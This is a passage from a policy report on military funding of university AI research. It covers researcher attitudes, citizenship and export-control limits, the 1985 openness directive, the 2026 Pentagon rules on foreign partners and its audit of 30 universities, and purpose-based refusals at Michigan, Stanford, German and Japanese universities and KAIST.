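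A list of names is weak evidence about the overall rate, because reporters notice famous people. The data on 42,000 researchers are a better guide, and they show a loss concentrated among the young. Gross and colleagues found the same pattern for the 1970s, but those scientists left as a sponsor withdrew, while AI researchers leave because another employer offers more. If the Pentagon cut its computing grants now, its former grant-holders would have far better offers than a physicist had in 1972, so more of them would probably leave universities. They would be less likely to end up teaching in a high school.

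More Pentagon money would not easily reverse the movement either. A grant can pay for students and some computing, but it cannot pay a professor an extra $1.5 million a year. Grants would probably do the most to keep researchers who would prefer to stay and lack only a modest budget. University rules on military research probably matter less to most AI researchers than pay and computers do, although no study has measured this directly.

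### Would AI researchers take the Pentagon's money?

The usual figures on attitudes toward military work are several years old. In 2019 the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy institute at Georgetown University, surveyed AI professionals about working on Pentagon projects. Axios' *AI talent appears open to working on defense* (2020) reported that of the 160 who responded, 38% were positive, nearly 40% were neutral and fewer than a quarter were negative. The title of CSET's *Cool Projects or Expanding the Efficiency of the Murderous American War Machine* reflects the range of opinion.

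The survey had only 160 respondents, so each of these percentages could be off by about eight points by chance, and by more if people with strong views were likelier to answer. It still suggests that refusal was a minority position among AI workers at the time, although employee protests had led some technology companies to withdraw from military projects. The large neutral group is harder to interpret, because a neutral person might accept a logistics project and refuse a targeting one.

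The RAND Corporation, a research institute that does much of its work for the Pentagon, surveyed software engineers and other technical staff in 2021. CSET's *DOD and the U.S. Tech Sector Relationship* compares that survey with CSET's own, which questioned people with AI skills at American AI companies, and warns that the two drew on different groups. RAND's respondents also worked in the private sector, so neither survey shows what professors or doctoral students thought.

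Nobody appears to have asked university AI researchers the same question in 2025 or 2026. In the closest large survey, *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) asked more than 4,000 AI researchers broader questions to see whether public debate and the priorities of technology companies matched the researchers' own opinions. They believe it is the largest survey of its kind. Asking a sample of that size about military sponsors would show how opinion differs between countries, between students and professors, and between people with and without military funding.

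The best available evidence of researchers' views on military funding is their behaviour. The Pentagon supplies a large share of the federal money for university computing, so many professors evidently accept it. But that share doesn't reflect the people who never applied, and a doctoral student whose supervisor has a Pentagon grant may have had no real choice of sponsor. Views may also have changed since 2019, when the Pentagon was a much smaller customer for AI than it is now.

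### Who may join the project

A researcher who is willing to do military-funded work must also be allowed to. American rules treat students differently by citizenship and immigration status, and the differences grow as research becomes more restricted.

| Kind of work | US citizens | Permanent residents | Students on temporary visas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open grant for fundamental research | Yes | Yes | Yes |
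| Work with export-controlled data | Yes | Yes | Usually only with a government licence |
| Contract limited to US citizens | Yes | No | No |
| Classified research | With a clearance | Only in rare exceptions | Only in rare exceptions |
| National Defense Science and Engineering Graduate Fellowship | Yes | No | No |

A university can apply for a licence to share export-controlled data with a foreign student, but the application takes time and may fail. A professor with a deadline has a reason to choose a student who doesn't need a licence, even if the professor would prefer the foreign student.

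Students need sponsorship from an employer or laboratory with a classified contract to get a security clearance. The government then investigates their past, including foreign relatives and contacts. Some citizens will fail to get a clearance or prefer not to try, so secret projects will be closed to them, as they were to most students in Stanford's electronics laboratories in the 1960s.

The division would be harder to manage in a computing department today, because students on temporary visas earn more than half of the computer science doctorates that American universities award. If a professor with ten doctoral students, six of them on visas, wins a contract that requires three US citizens, at most four of the students are eligible. Nearly all the citizens will then be working on the contract and all the foreign students on something else, regardless of their interests. A second contract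 of the same size would need outside staff. This is one reason a special laboratory, with its permanent engineers, can take on restricted work more easily than a teaching department.

The rules also affect who suffers when money stops. A citizen whose grant is late can look for other work while waiting, but a student or postdoc on a visa generally has to stay enrolled or employed to remain in the country. Export controls and citizenship clauses may also keep visa holders off other projects nearby. This may partly explain why many of the people Tham and colleagues studied seem to have left the United States permanently.

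Carnegie Endowment's *Who's Ahead in the Global AI Talent Race?* (2026), by Damien Ma and Binyi Yang, examines where leading AI researchers work. According to The Information's *China Leads U.S. in Top AI Talent, Study Finds*, the American share fell from 46.4% in 2022 to 34.2% in 2025, while China's rose from 27.1% to 40.6%. This was mainly because more Chinese researchers chose to stay and work at home, so the American share could fall without anyone leaving an American university. Military rules did not necessarily influence them. Still, a laboratory that can hire only Americans for its Pentagon work now chooses from a smaller share of the world's talent than in 2022.

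The division between citizens and foreign students continues after graduation. A citizen who has worked on a restricted project can move straight to a defence company or a special laboratory, often already holding a clearance. A foreign classmate who wants the same career usually has to obtain permanent residence and then, in most cases, wait five years to apply for citizenship.

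## How much openness survives when research is military-funded but unclassified?

Researchers can publish most of the unclassified work that the Pentagon funds on campus, but they are losing some of their freedom to choose partners. Under a 1985 presidential directive, fundamental research stays unrestricted unless the government classifies it. However, a project can lose that protection and become restricted research when the university signs a single clause. In 2026 the Pentagon added rules that leave the results open but forbid researchers to do the work with foreign organisations on official lists.

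### The settlement of the 1980s

In the 1970s American officials began to worry that the Soviet Union was getting military technology from open American sources. According to the 1985 Physics Today editorial *Ensuring that fundamental research remains unrestricted*, the debate in Washington began in 1976 with a report from the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon. The National Academy of Sciences and its sister academies later asked a panel led by Dale Corson, a former president of Cornell University, to study the problem.

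*Scientific Communication and National Security* (1982), the National Academies panel report usually called the Corson report, covers the use of export controls on conversation, among other subjects. Under those controls, a professor could need a licence to explain a controlled process to a foreign student.

The panel found that the Soviet Union had gained a good deal of American technology but that universities had supplied very little of it. It recommended no limits at all on university research unless a technology met four conditions together:

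- It was developing quickly, with little time between the science and its use.
- It had a direct military application, or it had both civilian and military uses and involved production techniques.
- Its transfer would give the Soviet Union a significant military benefit in the near term.
- The United States was the only source, or the other sources were friendly countries with equally secure controls.

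The panel said the government should consider classifying research that would clearly lead to military products in a short time. It also described "gray areas", where a technology met all four conditions but did not warrant classification. As a compromise in these cases, it accepted that the university would keep nationals of certain countries off the project and send papers to the sponsor and the publisher at the same time. The sponsor could ask for changes within 60 days, but the university would keep the right to publish.

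The Reagan administration set out to regulate this middle ground. The White House's *Scientific Communication and National Security* (1982), an order with the same title as the panel's report, directed officials from several agencies to draft a policy on "sensitive, but unclassified" research. Almost three years later, President Reagan approved the resulting policy, the White House's *National Policy on the Transfer of Scientific, Technical and Engineering Information* (1985), known as NSDD-189. It had no such category for fundamental research.

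Under the directive, the products of fundamental research remain unrestricted "to the maximum extent possible". If national security requires control, the agency must classify the work, and it should decide this before awarding the money. Universities got more than the Corson panel had asked for, since the panel would have allowed some limits on unclassified work, but only for fundamental research. Shea (2006), in *Balancing Scientific Publication and National Security Concerns*, a report for Congress, explained that the government relied on classification for fundamental research but used both classification and export controls for advanced technology.

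*Continuing debate over science and secrecy*, an article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, argued that a careful reading of NSDD-189 and its cover memorandum revealed a loophole. The directive's text has one plain gap. It forbids restrictions on unclassified fundamental research "except as provided in applicable U.S. Statutes". Export-control laws are statutes, and Congress can pass others. Congress later moved all satellites, including research satellites, from the Commerce Department's export system to the State Department's stricter one for weapons. COGR, an association of research universities, raised the problem in 2001, while noting that no one had revoked NSDD-189.

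The middle category also came back after the attacks of September 11, 2001, when agencies began to withhold more unclassified information. In 2002 the presidents of the National Academies warned that "poorly defined categories" of this kind would stifle science and weaken security, in a statement reproduced by the Acronym Institute, a disarmament research group. In 2010 President Obama replaced the agencies' many labels with a single system, controlled unclassified information, which made the category clearer but also permanent. The Pentagon has repeated its commitment to the 1985 policy, including in a memorandum to the armed services that appears in AAU's *DOD Reaffirms that Fundamental Research Results Should be Unrestricted*.

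### How a project loses its exemption

The Commerce Department controls exports of civilian technology with military uses, and the State Department controls exports of weapons and related items. Both exempt the results of fundamental research at American universities. A professor needs no licence to discuss exempt results with a student or visitor from any country.

The exemption depends much more on the terms of the work than on its subject. A project loses it if the university lets the sponsor approve or forbid publication, because results that need permission do not count as ordinarily published. A project also loses it if the university agrees to exclude foreigners for national security reasons. A study of submarine noise can therefore be exempt, while a study of potato storage can lose the exemption if the university accepts either restriction.

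When research loses the exemption, the university must check whether the technology is on a control list and whether a particular student's nationality requires a licence, but no one is automatically excluded. Research on potato storage would probably pass these checks, but research on submarine noise might not.

The exemption covers the researchers' findings but not information the sponsor gives them. If the Pentagon supplies controlled unclassified information, the university must protect it even if the rest of the project is open. A Pentagon contractor holding such information must normally meet 110 security requirements, including rules on passwords, encryption and visitors. A computing laboratory with shared servers and students' own laptops would struggle to meet them, so many universities keep this work on a separate system or in a separate building.

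### One project from solicitation to release

Suppose a professor wants to train a neural network to recognise vehicles partly hidden by trees or smoke. Both self-driving cars and armed drones need this ability.

If the Navy's research office issues a call for proposals for applied research (6.2), a professor who wins funding can expect to publish, because the Pentagon normally treats applied research on a campus as fundamental. The project would probably be restricted from the start if the call came from an advanced development programme (6.3), required tests on a particular Navy drone, or stated that applicants would handle controlled unclassified information.

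The Navy accepts the proposal and offers a draft contract with a standard Pentagon clause that forbids the university to release unclassified information about the work without the contracting officer's written approval. The clause exempts projects that the officer has determined in writing to be fundamental research, so the university's contracts office asks for that determination. Without it, the project becomes restricted when the university signs, even if the officer later approves every paper. A clause giving the Navy 30 days to comment on drafts would not make the project restricted, as long as the professor could ignore the comments. If a defence company held the main contract, the university would still need the Navy's written determination, not just the company's assurance.

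A Navy engineer then offers thousands of infrared pictures of military vehicles, marked as controlled unclassified information. Accepting them would probably end the exemption, because the Pentagon's clause exempts only projects that involve no such information. The professor could instead develop the method on public pictures and let Navy staff test it on the restricted ones.

Next, a doctoral student from China joins the group. While the project is exempt, she can read the code, attend every meeting and use the results in her thesis. If the project were restricted and the technology were on a control list, the university would probably have to apply for a licence or keep her away from the technology. The professor can also lose the exemption by accident. If the Navy's programme manager says by phone that he would prefer no Chinese students, and the professor agrees, the university may have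 accepted a limit on participation that is not in the contract.

At the end, the group publishes its paper, its code and the network's weights, which are the numbers learned in training. Export rules generally treat these as published once anyone can download them for free. The Navy might ask the group to withhold a version tuned to recognise particular military vehicles. If the university agreed, that version would be restricted, but the general method and original weights could stay public if the group had kept them separate from it.

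Releasing a model's weights requires more care than publishing a paper, because a network can retain traces of its training images. Weights are also a newer subject for export law. In January 2025 the Commerce Department issued a rule on the weights of the very largest models, but it exempted published weights, and in May 2025 the department said it would not enforce the rule. A vision model from a campus laboratory would have been far too small for the rule to cover.

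The exemption, like Stanford's openness rule, does not depend on a project's purpose, so nobody in this sequence had to ask whether the network would help a drone find a target.

### How much campus research is restricted?

Universities seldom publicise how many restricted projects they accept. The student newspaper Minnesota Daily obtained figures for the University of Minnesota by requesting public data. Reporters could not easily do the same at MIT or Stanford, because public-records laws generally do not cover private universities.

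From 2010 to 2019 the University of Minnesota approved at most one restricted project a year, and in several years none. The number rose in 2020 and stayed higher, averaging five a year over the five years to November 2025. An internal presentation attributed the increase to researchers' interests and needs, and to growing federal limits on publication and foreign participation.

Five projects a year is very few for a large research university, so the figures do not suggest that secrecy has spread through most of its laboratories. They are also a rough measure, because they count approvals, not money or people, and some of the projects may protect a company's trade secrets rather than military information. But approvals have clearly risen, and the rise began well before the university made approval easier.

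It did that in July 2025. Previously a subcommittee of the University Senate reviewed every request for an exception to the openness policy, and the vice president for research made the final decision. The university now sorts requests by risk:

| Level | Typical restriction | Who approves it |
|---|---|---|
| Low | Excludes people from foreign countries of concern | Associate vice president for research |
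| Medium | May exclude anyone who is not a US citizen or permanent resident | Vice president for research |
| High | Forbids publication or excludes everyone who is not American | Full committee review |

A project that excludes every Chinese student now counts as low risk and can go ahead without committee review. That label may suit the university's legal office, but it doesn't reflect the loss to students barred from the project.

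The administration justified the change partly by questioning the committee's expertise. A 2023 task force planning a national security institute, which the university later cancelled, said that committee members might not know enough about national security to judge requests, and that uncertainty about exceptions discouraged professors from applying. The task force also acknowledged that restricted work could limit what graduate students put in their theses and put foreign students at a disadvantage in finding supervisors and jobs.

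Professors who value defence money can share those concerns. Perry Leo, who heads the aerospace engineering department, told the newspaper that the Pentagon had paid for good basic research there, but he wanted doctoral students to publish in the open literature. The mathematician Richard McGehee rejected secret projects altogether, arguing that universities exist to teach and to do research for everyone.

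### Rules about the partner

Minnesota's figures do not reflect the newest federal rules, which can forbid certain partners even when a project is fully publishable. A Pentagon memorandum of January 7, 2026, on the security of fundamental research barred research awards to companies on an official list of Chinese military companies, according to the Department of War's *The War Department Strengthens Measures to Protect DOW‑Funded Research*. The memorandum also set up a shared repository of risk reviews, called for automated vetting of researchers where practicable, and added yearly spot checks of awards. A House committee that investigates the Chinese Communist Party said its findings had prompted the measures, according to Lokmat Times' *Pentagon tightens research security after probe flags China-linked collaborations* (2026).

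The detailed rules are in a decision matrix, which Pentagon research offices use to screen proposals they have already selected for funding. The current version, released in March (Department of War, 2026), bars the use of Pentagon money for fundamental research done with any organisation on any of 13 federal lists, or with that organisation's equipment. The 2025 version referred to only four lists, according to *Department of War updates its research security decision matrix* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Hogan Lovells. The Pentagon did relax one rule, and now reviews the past five years of a researcher's foreign ties instead of ten.

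The consequences depend on what the reviewers find about the project's key researchers:

| Finding | Consequence |
|---|---|
| The project includes a listed organisation or its employees | No funding |
| A key researcher is taking part in a "malign" foreign talent programme | No funding |
| A key researcher held a post at a listed organisation in the past five years | Funding only with measures to reduce the risk |
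| A key researcher wrote a paper in the past five years with someone at a listed organisation | Funding only with such measures, but no rejection on this ground alone |
| A key researcher first filed a patent on US-funded work in China, Russia, Iran or North Korea in the past five years | Funding only with such measures |
| A key researcher works with foreign colleagues who raise none of these concerns | No extra conditions |

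A malign talent programme is, broadly, a foreign scheme that rewards researchers for harmful commitments, such as handing over unpublished results or hiding their membership from their university. The definition also covers recruitment programmes sponsored by China, Russia, Iran or North Korea.

The list most relevant to universities comes from section 1286 of a 2018 defence law, and the Pentagon updated it in July 2026. It has about 130 entries, most of them Chinese and the rest Russian or Iranian. The Department of War's *Fiscal Year 2025 Lists Published in Response to Section 1286* includes several institutions that matter a great deal in AI, among them Shanghai Jiao Tong University, Fudan University, the University of Science and Technology of China and the Institute of Computing Technology of the Chinese Academy of Sciences. It also includes laboratories for radar signals and image processing,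 whose military connection is easier to see. Peking University and Zhejiang University are not on it, and Tsinghua University appears only through its centre for security and strategy.

Under these rules, if the professor in the invented vision project wanted to build a data set with a colleague at Shanghai Jiao Tong, the Navy could not pay for that work without a waiver. If the two had only written a paper together in 2023, the Navy could fund the project but would require some measure to reduce the risk, even though the university was not yet subject to today's rules when the paper appeared. The laboratory would also have to be careful with equipment, because many vision researchers film with drones made by the Chinese company DJI. The Commerce Department put DJI on its Entity List, one of the 13 lists, in 2020.

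The Chinese doctoral student would have less to fear, because the matrix's definition of an affiliation excludes undergraduate and graduate students. A degree from a listed university would not count against her, although a postdoctoral post there would. In slides from 2023, when it introduced its *Policy for Risk-Based Security Reviews of Fundamental Research*, the Department of Defense also committed itself to open science and to the involvement of "talented foreign students and researchers".

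Co-authorship is the larger practical problem. Hogan Lovells points out that modern papers often have many international authors, some of whom contribute very little, and that the Pentagon has already asked universities to explain such links. Explaining them is likely to be a heavy burden in AI because many of the field's leading researchers work in China.

The 2026 rules depart more from the Corson panel's approach than from the wording of NSDD-189, the 1985 directive. The panel was willing to exclude some foreigners, but only from work that met its four conditions. The new bans apply to all Pentagon-funded fundamental research, from target recognition to pure mathematics. Congress put the ban on partners from the section 1286 list into the defence law for fiscal year 2026, so that ban fits NSDD-189's exception for statutes. The Pentagon extended the ban to the other lists largely through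 its own memorandums, so the extension has a weaker claim to the exception.

The ban also protects only part of the vision group's work, since a researcher in Shanghai can download its paper, code and weights on the day they appear. A barred partner loses only the months of earlier access, the failed attempts that nobody publishes, and the practical knowledge that people gain by working together. These may be valuable in making semiconductors or materials, where much of the skill is hard to write down, but they are less valuable in a computing project that releases everything. The rules on talent programmes have a stronger justification, because a professor with a hidden contract to pass on unpublished work damages open science as well as national security.

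### What thirty universities cut

On August 17, 2026, the Pentagon ordered 30 American universities and research institutions to review their academic, financial and research ties with organisations on the section 1286 list. The order also covered groups linked to renamed Confucius Institutes, cultural centres backed by the Chinese government. The Department of War (2026) told the institutions to assess whether they had exposed sensitive or export-controlled research, end "problematic partnerships" and report by August 31. It made their eligibility for future federal research funding depend on doing so.

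The Pentagon did not publish the institutions' names, according to Military Times' *Pentagon scrutinizes foreign research ties at 30 US academic institutions* (2026). Physics World's *US orders universities to audit foreign research ties* (2026) identified Harvard, MIT, Cornell and Johns Hopkins among them and reported that the Pentagon had not explained its choice. The order went further than the decision matrix, which concerns proposals for Pentagon funding, because an audit of a university's foreign ties could include exchange programmes or joint degrees that had never received Pentagon money. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) expected scrutiny of joint research, visiting scholars, faculty appointments, technology licences and foreign-funded laboratories.

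In October the Pentagon announced that all 30 audited universities had dealt with the foreign ties it had identified. *Pentagon Says All 30 Audited Universities Cut Ties With Foreign Entities* (2026) reported more than 80 "termination-related actions". The College Fix's *Universities end 80 foreign agreements after national security audit* (2026) described these as relationships that universities had ended or would end. The announcement did not name the partners or break the cuts down by field, so it is impossible to tell how many involved AI, or whether they ended active laboratories or agreements that existed mainly on paper.

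Some universities also ended ties with organisations that were not on the section 1286 list, as a precaution. The Pentagon praised seven institutions for quick and significant action, including Penn State and the University of Texas at Austin, two of the largest university recipients of its money. One of its officials commended them for not "settling for minimum compliance". A university that depends on the Pentagon therefore has a reason to give up even lawful partnerships. University notices to staff can also discourage such partnerships. In *Faculty researchers encouraged to review updated federal research restrictions*, Jackson told professors at the University of North Carolina at Charlotte that one restricted collaboration might affect the whole university's ability to win federal money.

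The Pentagon said it wanted to prevent unauthorised transfers of technology, theft of intellectual property and exploitation by adversaries. Emil Michael, its research chief, said that institutions receiving taxpayers' money must meet the highest security standards. A sponsor may reasonably refuse to pay for work with a foreign military laboratory, and several entries on the list are such laboratories. But the Pentagon's announcements of the order and its results gave no example of a technology that any of the 30 had lost through these ties.

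Two unions, the American Federation of Teachers and the American Association of University Professors, condemned the order while accepting that national security is a legitimate concern. They said universities had two weeks to investigate years of activity, the government had not disclosed its standards for choosing the 30 or shown evidence of wrongdoing, and the demand risked racial and national-origin profiling. They also doubted that the Pentagon had the legal authority to put all federal research money at risk, not just its own.

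The point about authority is the strongest. The 2026 law limits only what the Pentagon may do with its own funds, while the order referred to federal research funding in general. The complaint about standards is partly right, because the lists and the matrix are public but the reasons for choosing these 30 universities are not. The evidence on profiling is less direct. The rules apply to institutions rather than nationalities, but a professor educated in China is much more likely to have co-authors at listed universities, so even careful enforcement would fall most heavily on Chinese-born researchers. Rushed enforcement would make this worse, because dropping a partner is quicker than finding out what the partnership involved.

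China's embassy urged the United States to "abandon the Cold War mentality", according to Physics World. Experts quoted in Times Higher Education's *Threat to US-China partnerships 'damaging for both'* (2026) described a "steady erosion" of research ties that harms both countries.

Professors who dislike these conditions may not be able to escape them by changing sponsors. In July 2026 the National Science Foundation announced plans for a similar ban, starting in fiscal year 2027. AIP's *The Week of July 13, 2026* (2026) reported that researchers would be barred from using the foundation's money to work with organisations that the Pentagon and other agencies had flagged as security risks. A computer scientist who gave up a Navy grant for one from the foundation could publish just as freely, but still could not use the money to work with a colleague at a flagged university in Shanghai.

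## Can a university refuse research because of its purpose?

Universities can refuse research because of its purpose, and some have written rules to do so, but the rules have stopped few projects. Michigan's rule covered only secret contracts, and a vice president overruled the best-documented refusal made under it. Bavaria has forbidden its universities to adopt such rules. In Japan, universities kept away from a defence fund for years, then applied in record numbers when their budgets tightened. People who want these rules think openness is not enough, because a professor can obey Stanford's ban on secrecy, or qualify for the export-control exemption, and still improve a weapon.

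### Michigan's end-use clause

An end-use clause is a university rule that bars research because of its intended use. The University of Michigan wrote one after people on campus learned of its military projects in Southeast Asia, some of them run by its Willow Run Laboratories. In 1968 the faculty's representative assembly barred contracts "the specific purpose of which is to destroy human beings" or to incapacitate them. A faculty committee then reviewed every proposal for classified research.

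The words "specific purpose" were open to interpretation. The committee once debated a proposal for research that the Army's tank command would sponsor. Its defender conceded that the results could help the Army detect enemy vehicles, but said that this was not the mission of the research. One member objected that the project would make weapons more effective. Others answered that the tank command was probably no worse than other sponsors, and that the Pentagon uses both open and secret research to develop weapons.

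Critics complained that the university seldom enforced the rule, and about 60 professors joined a sit-in and fast against classified research. In January 1972 the regents, who govern the university, approved a stricter policy that barred classified research if "any specific purpose" was to destroy human life, or if that result was clearly foreseeable. Researchers also had to be able to publish their results within a year of finishing. By the 1980s a special panel and the faculty's Research Policies Committee reviewed each classified proposal, but the vice president for research could overrule them.

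The Michigan Daily's *Regents to add chapter in long research debate* (1987) describes a dispute over a classified Navy project that required access to ships. Theodore Birdsall, a professor of electrical engineering and computer science, had worked on it for more than 30 years. In 1984 a university committee rejected an extension because the work could be applied to killing or maiming people, but the vice president overruled the committee. Members who opposed the project said it had direct uses in anti-submarine warfare. Birdsall said no such use would be possible for at least 40 years, but the clause on killing or maiming had no time limit. In April 1987 the committee approved his next extension.

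The other refusal, in 1985, concerned a classified study of arms control by the political scientist Raymond Tanter. This time the vice president agreed with the committee. The project was reportedly refused because it did not meet the conditions on publication, so the end-use clause had little to do with it. Yet complaints about Tanter's academic freedom led the regents to ask for a review of the whole policy.

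Nine of the review committee's 12 members recommended dropping the end-use clause and requiring researchers to publish within a year after their funding ended, with a few exceptions. The other three wanted almost no restrictions. George Carignan, who chaired the Research Policies Committee, thought that the Vietnam War had shaped opinion in the 1960s and that people had since returned to "more traditional principles", above all academic freedom.

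The student government wanted the clause to cover all sponsored research, which would have had a much larger effect. The Pentagon paid for $10.5 million of research at Michigan in 1986. According to Lincoln (1987), a student journalist, only two classified projects remained the next year, worth less than $500,000 in total. The clause therefore applied to at most about a twentieth of the university's Pentagon money.

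The regents abolished the clause in April 1987. Under the new policy, the university would accept a classified project if its purpose was "clearly in the public interest". Supporters of almost any weapon could claim that work on it met this test. The regents also ended central review of classified proposals and left decisions to the researchers, department chairs, deans and the vice president. Daniel Axelrod, a physicist, predicted that the university would freely accept defence contracts. Neil Gerl, a research administrator, expected no change unless the faculty changed.

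Gerl's forecast was more accurate for secret work. The University of Michigan's *Resolution Delegating Duties and Responsibilities Concerning Access To, Management, Handling, and Protection* (2019) reports that a small share of research used classified information between 1973 and 2011. The university's security clearance ended in 2011 because no project needed it. Some faculty oversight also survived. According to the University of Michigan's *Implementation of the Regents’ Policy on Research Grants, Contracts, and Agreements, FY06* (2007), the vice president consulted the Research Policies Committee once a year and reported to the regents, but the committee no longer reviewed individual proposals on the basis of purpose.

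### X-ray lasers and the missile-defence pledge

The Pentagon began rebuilding its ties with universities well before Michigan dropped its clause. Pentagon support for university research rose by nearly 70% in the three years from 1976, according to Science for the People. In two disputes in the 1980s, over nuclear weapons and missile defence, opponents had no end-use clause to invoke.

In 1983 the federal government proposed to involve the Stanford Synchrotron Radiation Laboratory in research on nuclear weapons and X-ray lasers. Scientists in many fields shared the laboratory, which produced intense X-rays from electrons circling in a ring. Lawrence Livermore, one of the two main American laboratories for designing nuclear weapons, hoped to build X-ray lasers, powered by nuclear explosions, that could destroy missiles in flight.

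The Stanford Daily's *Stanford U. Up in Arms Over Nukes* reported that the student senate voted 14 to 3 against the research, skipping its usual committee hearings. A more strongly worded petition against all nuclear weapons research on campus drew signatures from 1,572 students, 45 professors and 75 other staff. About 150 people marched to the office of Stanford's president, Donald Kennedy, who had said he would not interfere with the proposal. Stanford's openness rule did not help the protesters because it does not consider the purpose of research. Scientists from the weapons laboratories later used the X-ray source.

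President Reagan announced his missile-defence programme, the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), in 1983. In 1985 physicists at Cornell and the University of Illinois wrote a pledge not to seek or accept SDI money. They argued that a shield for the whole population was not technically feasible and that trying to build one would speed up the arms race. By 1986 about 6,500 scientists and engineers had signed, including more than half of the professors in the top 20 physics departments. The computer scientist David Parnas resigned from an SDI advisory panel on computing in June 1985, arguing that no one could trust the system's software because no one could test it under realistic conditions.

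The signers enforced the pledge only on themselves, so no majority imposed it on colleagues who disagreed. Because it named a single programme, SDI, nobody had to judge whether a particular laser or algorithm was a weapon. Its weakness was that other researchers could take the money, and SDI did not lack applicants. "People go where the bucks are," said James Ionson, who ran SDI's office for university research. The University of Texas alone won almost $26 million. The pledge probably had more effect as a public judgement by experts than as a boycott, at a time when Congress was giving the programme less than Reagan requested.

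### German civil clauses and Bavaria's ban

A civil clause (*Zivilklausel*) is the German form of an end-use clause and commits a university to civilian or peaceful research. The University of Bremen adopted the first in 1986. Its academic senate rejected research with military uses or aims and called on the university's members to turn down topics and money that could serve armament. About 70 German universities and colleges have a civil clause, according to *Militarisation of the education sector by law*, from the Fritz Bauer Forum, a human-rights centre that opposes the Bavarian law.

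Some civil clauses are part of a university's constitution, while others are statements of principle with no review procedure or penalty. Enforcement usually depends on professors not applying for military money or on an academic senate taking up a complaint. Refusals are hard to count because a professor who knows the rule may never submit the proposal. State politics also affects whether universities adopt these clauses. North Rhine-Westphalia required its universities to adopt them in 2014 and dropped the requirement in 2019.

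In July 2024, Bavaria prohibited civil clauses, which restrict university research to civilian uses. The *Gesetz zur Förderung der Bundeswehr in Bayern* ("Law to Support the Armed Forces in Bavaria"; Bayerisches Gesetz- und Verordnungsblatt, 2024) also permits Germany and its NATO allies to use research results for military purposes. Universities "should" cooperate with the armed forces, and they had to do so if the state's science ministry found, at the armed forces' request, that national security required it. No Bavarian university had a civil clause, so the ban affected only future ones.

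About 200 plaintiffs, including the education union GEW, challenged the law. On March 3, 2026, the Bavarian Constitutional Court struck down the compulsory cooperation because only the federal parliament may legislate on national defence, but it left the general instruction to cooperate in place (Bayerischer Verfassungsgerichtshof, *Pressemitteilung zur Entscheidung des Bayerischen Verfassungsgerichtshofs vom 3. März 2026*, 2026).

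The court also left the ban on civil clauses in place, but did not fully examine it. The judges found that the plaintiffs had not shown how the ban could violate their basic rights. As the court read it, the ban gives the army no power to take researchers' results and only stops universities from preventing inventors from using their own results for military purposes. The court added that if the ban infringed universities' right to govern themselves, only a holder of that right could complain, and no university or faculty was among the plaintiffs. GEW Bayern's *Verfassungsgericht stoppt Zwang zur Bundeswehr-Kooperation an Hochschulen* (2026) called the ruling a large partial success, which is fair for compulsory cooperation but not for civil clauses.

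### Japan's defence research fund

The Science Council of Japan, which represents the country's scientists, declared in 1950 that they would never take part in research for war, and repeated the commitment in 1967. In 2015 the defence ministry opened a fund for basic research that might later be useful for defence equipment. 阿曽沼 (2015), an official of the ministry's equipment agency, explained in *防衛省によるデュアルユース技術取り込みのための新たな仕組み「安全保障技術研究推進制度」の創設について* that the boundary between civilian and military technology had blurred, so the ministry wanted a way to bring in research that served both.

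The Science Council of Japan's *Statement on Research for Military Security* (2017) affirmed the council's two earlier declarations against military research. It objected that the defence ministry's research fund chose projects for their likely value to defence equipment, and that ministry officials rather than outside experts supervised the work. It asked each university to review the aims, methods and possible applications of proposals that might serve military research. It also advised scientists to judge the source of the money before they started, because others might later use the results for military purposes against their wishes. The council could not stop anyone from applying.

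*令和８年度 安全保障技術研究推進制度 公募要領 説明資料* (2026), an applicants' guide from the ministry's agency 防衛装備庁, answers that outside experts select the projects, officials do not interfere in the research, and the ministry does not limit publication. If the ministry keeps these promises, the fund would probably satisfy a rule like Stanford's, and the remaining dispute would be about its purpose and sponsor.

The table gives applications in selected years from 防衛省's *安全保障技術研究推進制度 令和７年度の応募状況について* (2025), a defence ministry notice. The first two budgets come from the guide.

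| Fiscal year | Budget (billion yen) | Applications from universities | Applications from companies | All applications |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 0.3 | 58 | 29 | 109 |
| 2016 | 0.6 | 23 | 10 | 44 |
| 2017 | 11.0 | 22 | 55 | 104 |
| 2019 | 10.1 | 9 | 59 | 101 |
| 2022 | 10.1 | 11 | 55 | 102 |
| 2024 | 10.4 | 44 | 104 | 203 |
| 2025 | 11.4 | 123 | 134 | 340 |

The largest fall in university applications came in 2016, before the council's statement of March 2017. It happened probably partly because the fund had accepted only nine of the 109 proposals in its first year, and company applications fell just as steeply. The 2017 applications are better evidence of the statement's influence. The budget rose eighteenfold that year and companies sent in more than five times as many proposals, but universities sent one fewer. Hokkaido University withdrew from the programme in 2018. Japan Press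 (2019) quoted the astrophysicist Satoru Ikeuchi, a critic of military research, who thought the council's objection might explain the decline but noted that some institutions had become habitual applicants.

The boycott then collapsed. In 2026 universities sent in 291 of the 560 applications and won 30 of the 47 awards, according to 信濃毎日新聞's *大学と軍事研究 学問の府の責務手放すな* (2026), a regional newspaper editorial that opposes the trend. Eleven universities won for the first time. One was Shinshu University, which had forbidden applications because the military might use the results. It lifted the ban in November 2025 and won three awards, including one for storing hydrogen and methane at ordinary pressure. Shinshu said it had reviewed the proposals strictly, but the editorial complained that the university had not made the procedure clear.

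The editorial blames falling state grants to national universities since 2004 and political pressure on the Science Council, which the government has turned from a state body into a corporation. Times Higher Education's *Japanese universities ‘cautiously commit’ to defence research* (2026) also cites financial pressure, along with growing insecurity in the region. The council's position may also have mattered. Мулько (2026), in *Университеты Японии отбросили табу на военные исследования*, relays a *South China Morning Post* interview with Misato Matsuoka of Teikyo University, who said the council had taken a more balanced view of dual-use technology since 2022. University applications doubled in 2023, which fits this timing, and have grown quickly since. The fund's budget barely changed over those years, so a sudden increase in available money cannot explain the rise.

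### The boycott of KAIST

Researchers outside a university can also put pressure on it. In February 2018 KAIST, a leading South Korean technical university, opened a research centre for defence and AI with Hanwha Systems, an arms company. Toby Walsh of the University of New South Wales organised a boycott, which more than 50 AI researchers from about 30 countries announced in early April. They would not visit KAIST, host its staff or join its projects until its president promised that the centre would not develop autonomous weapons without meaningful human control.

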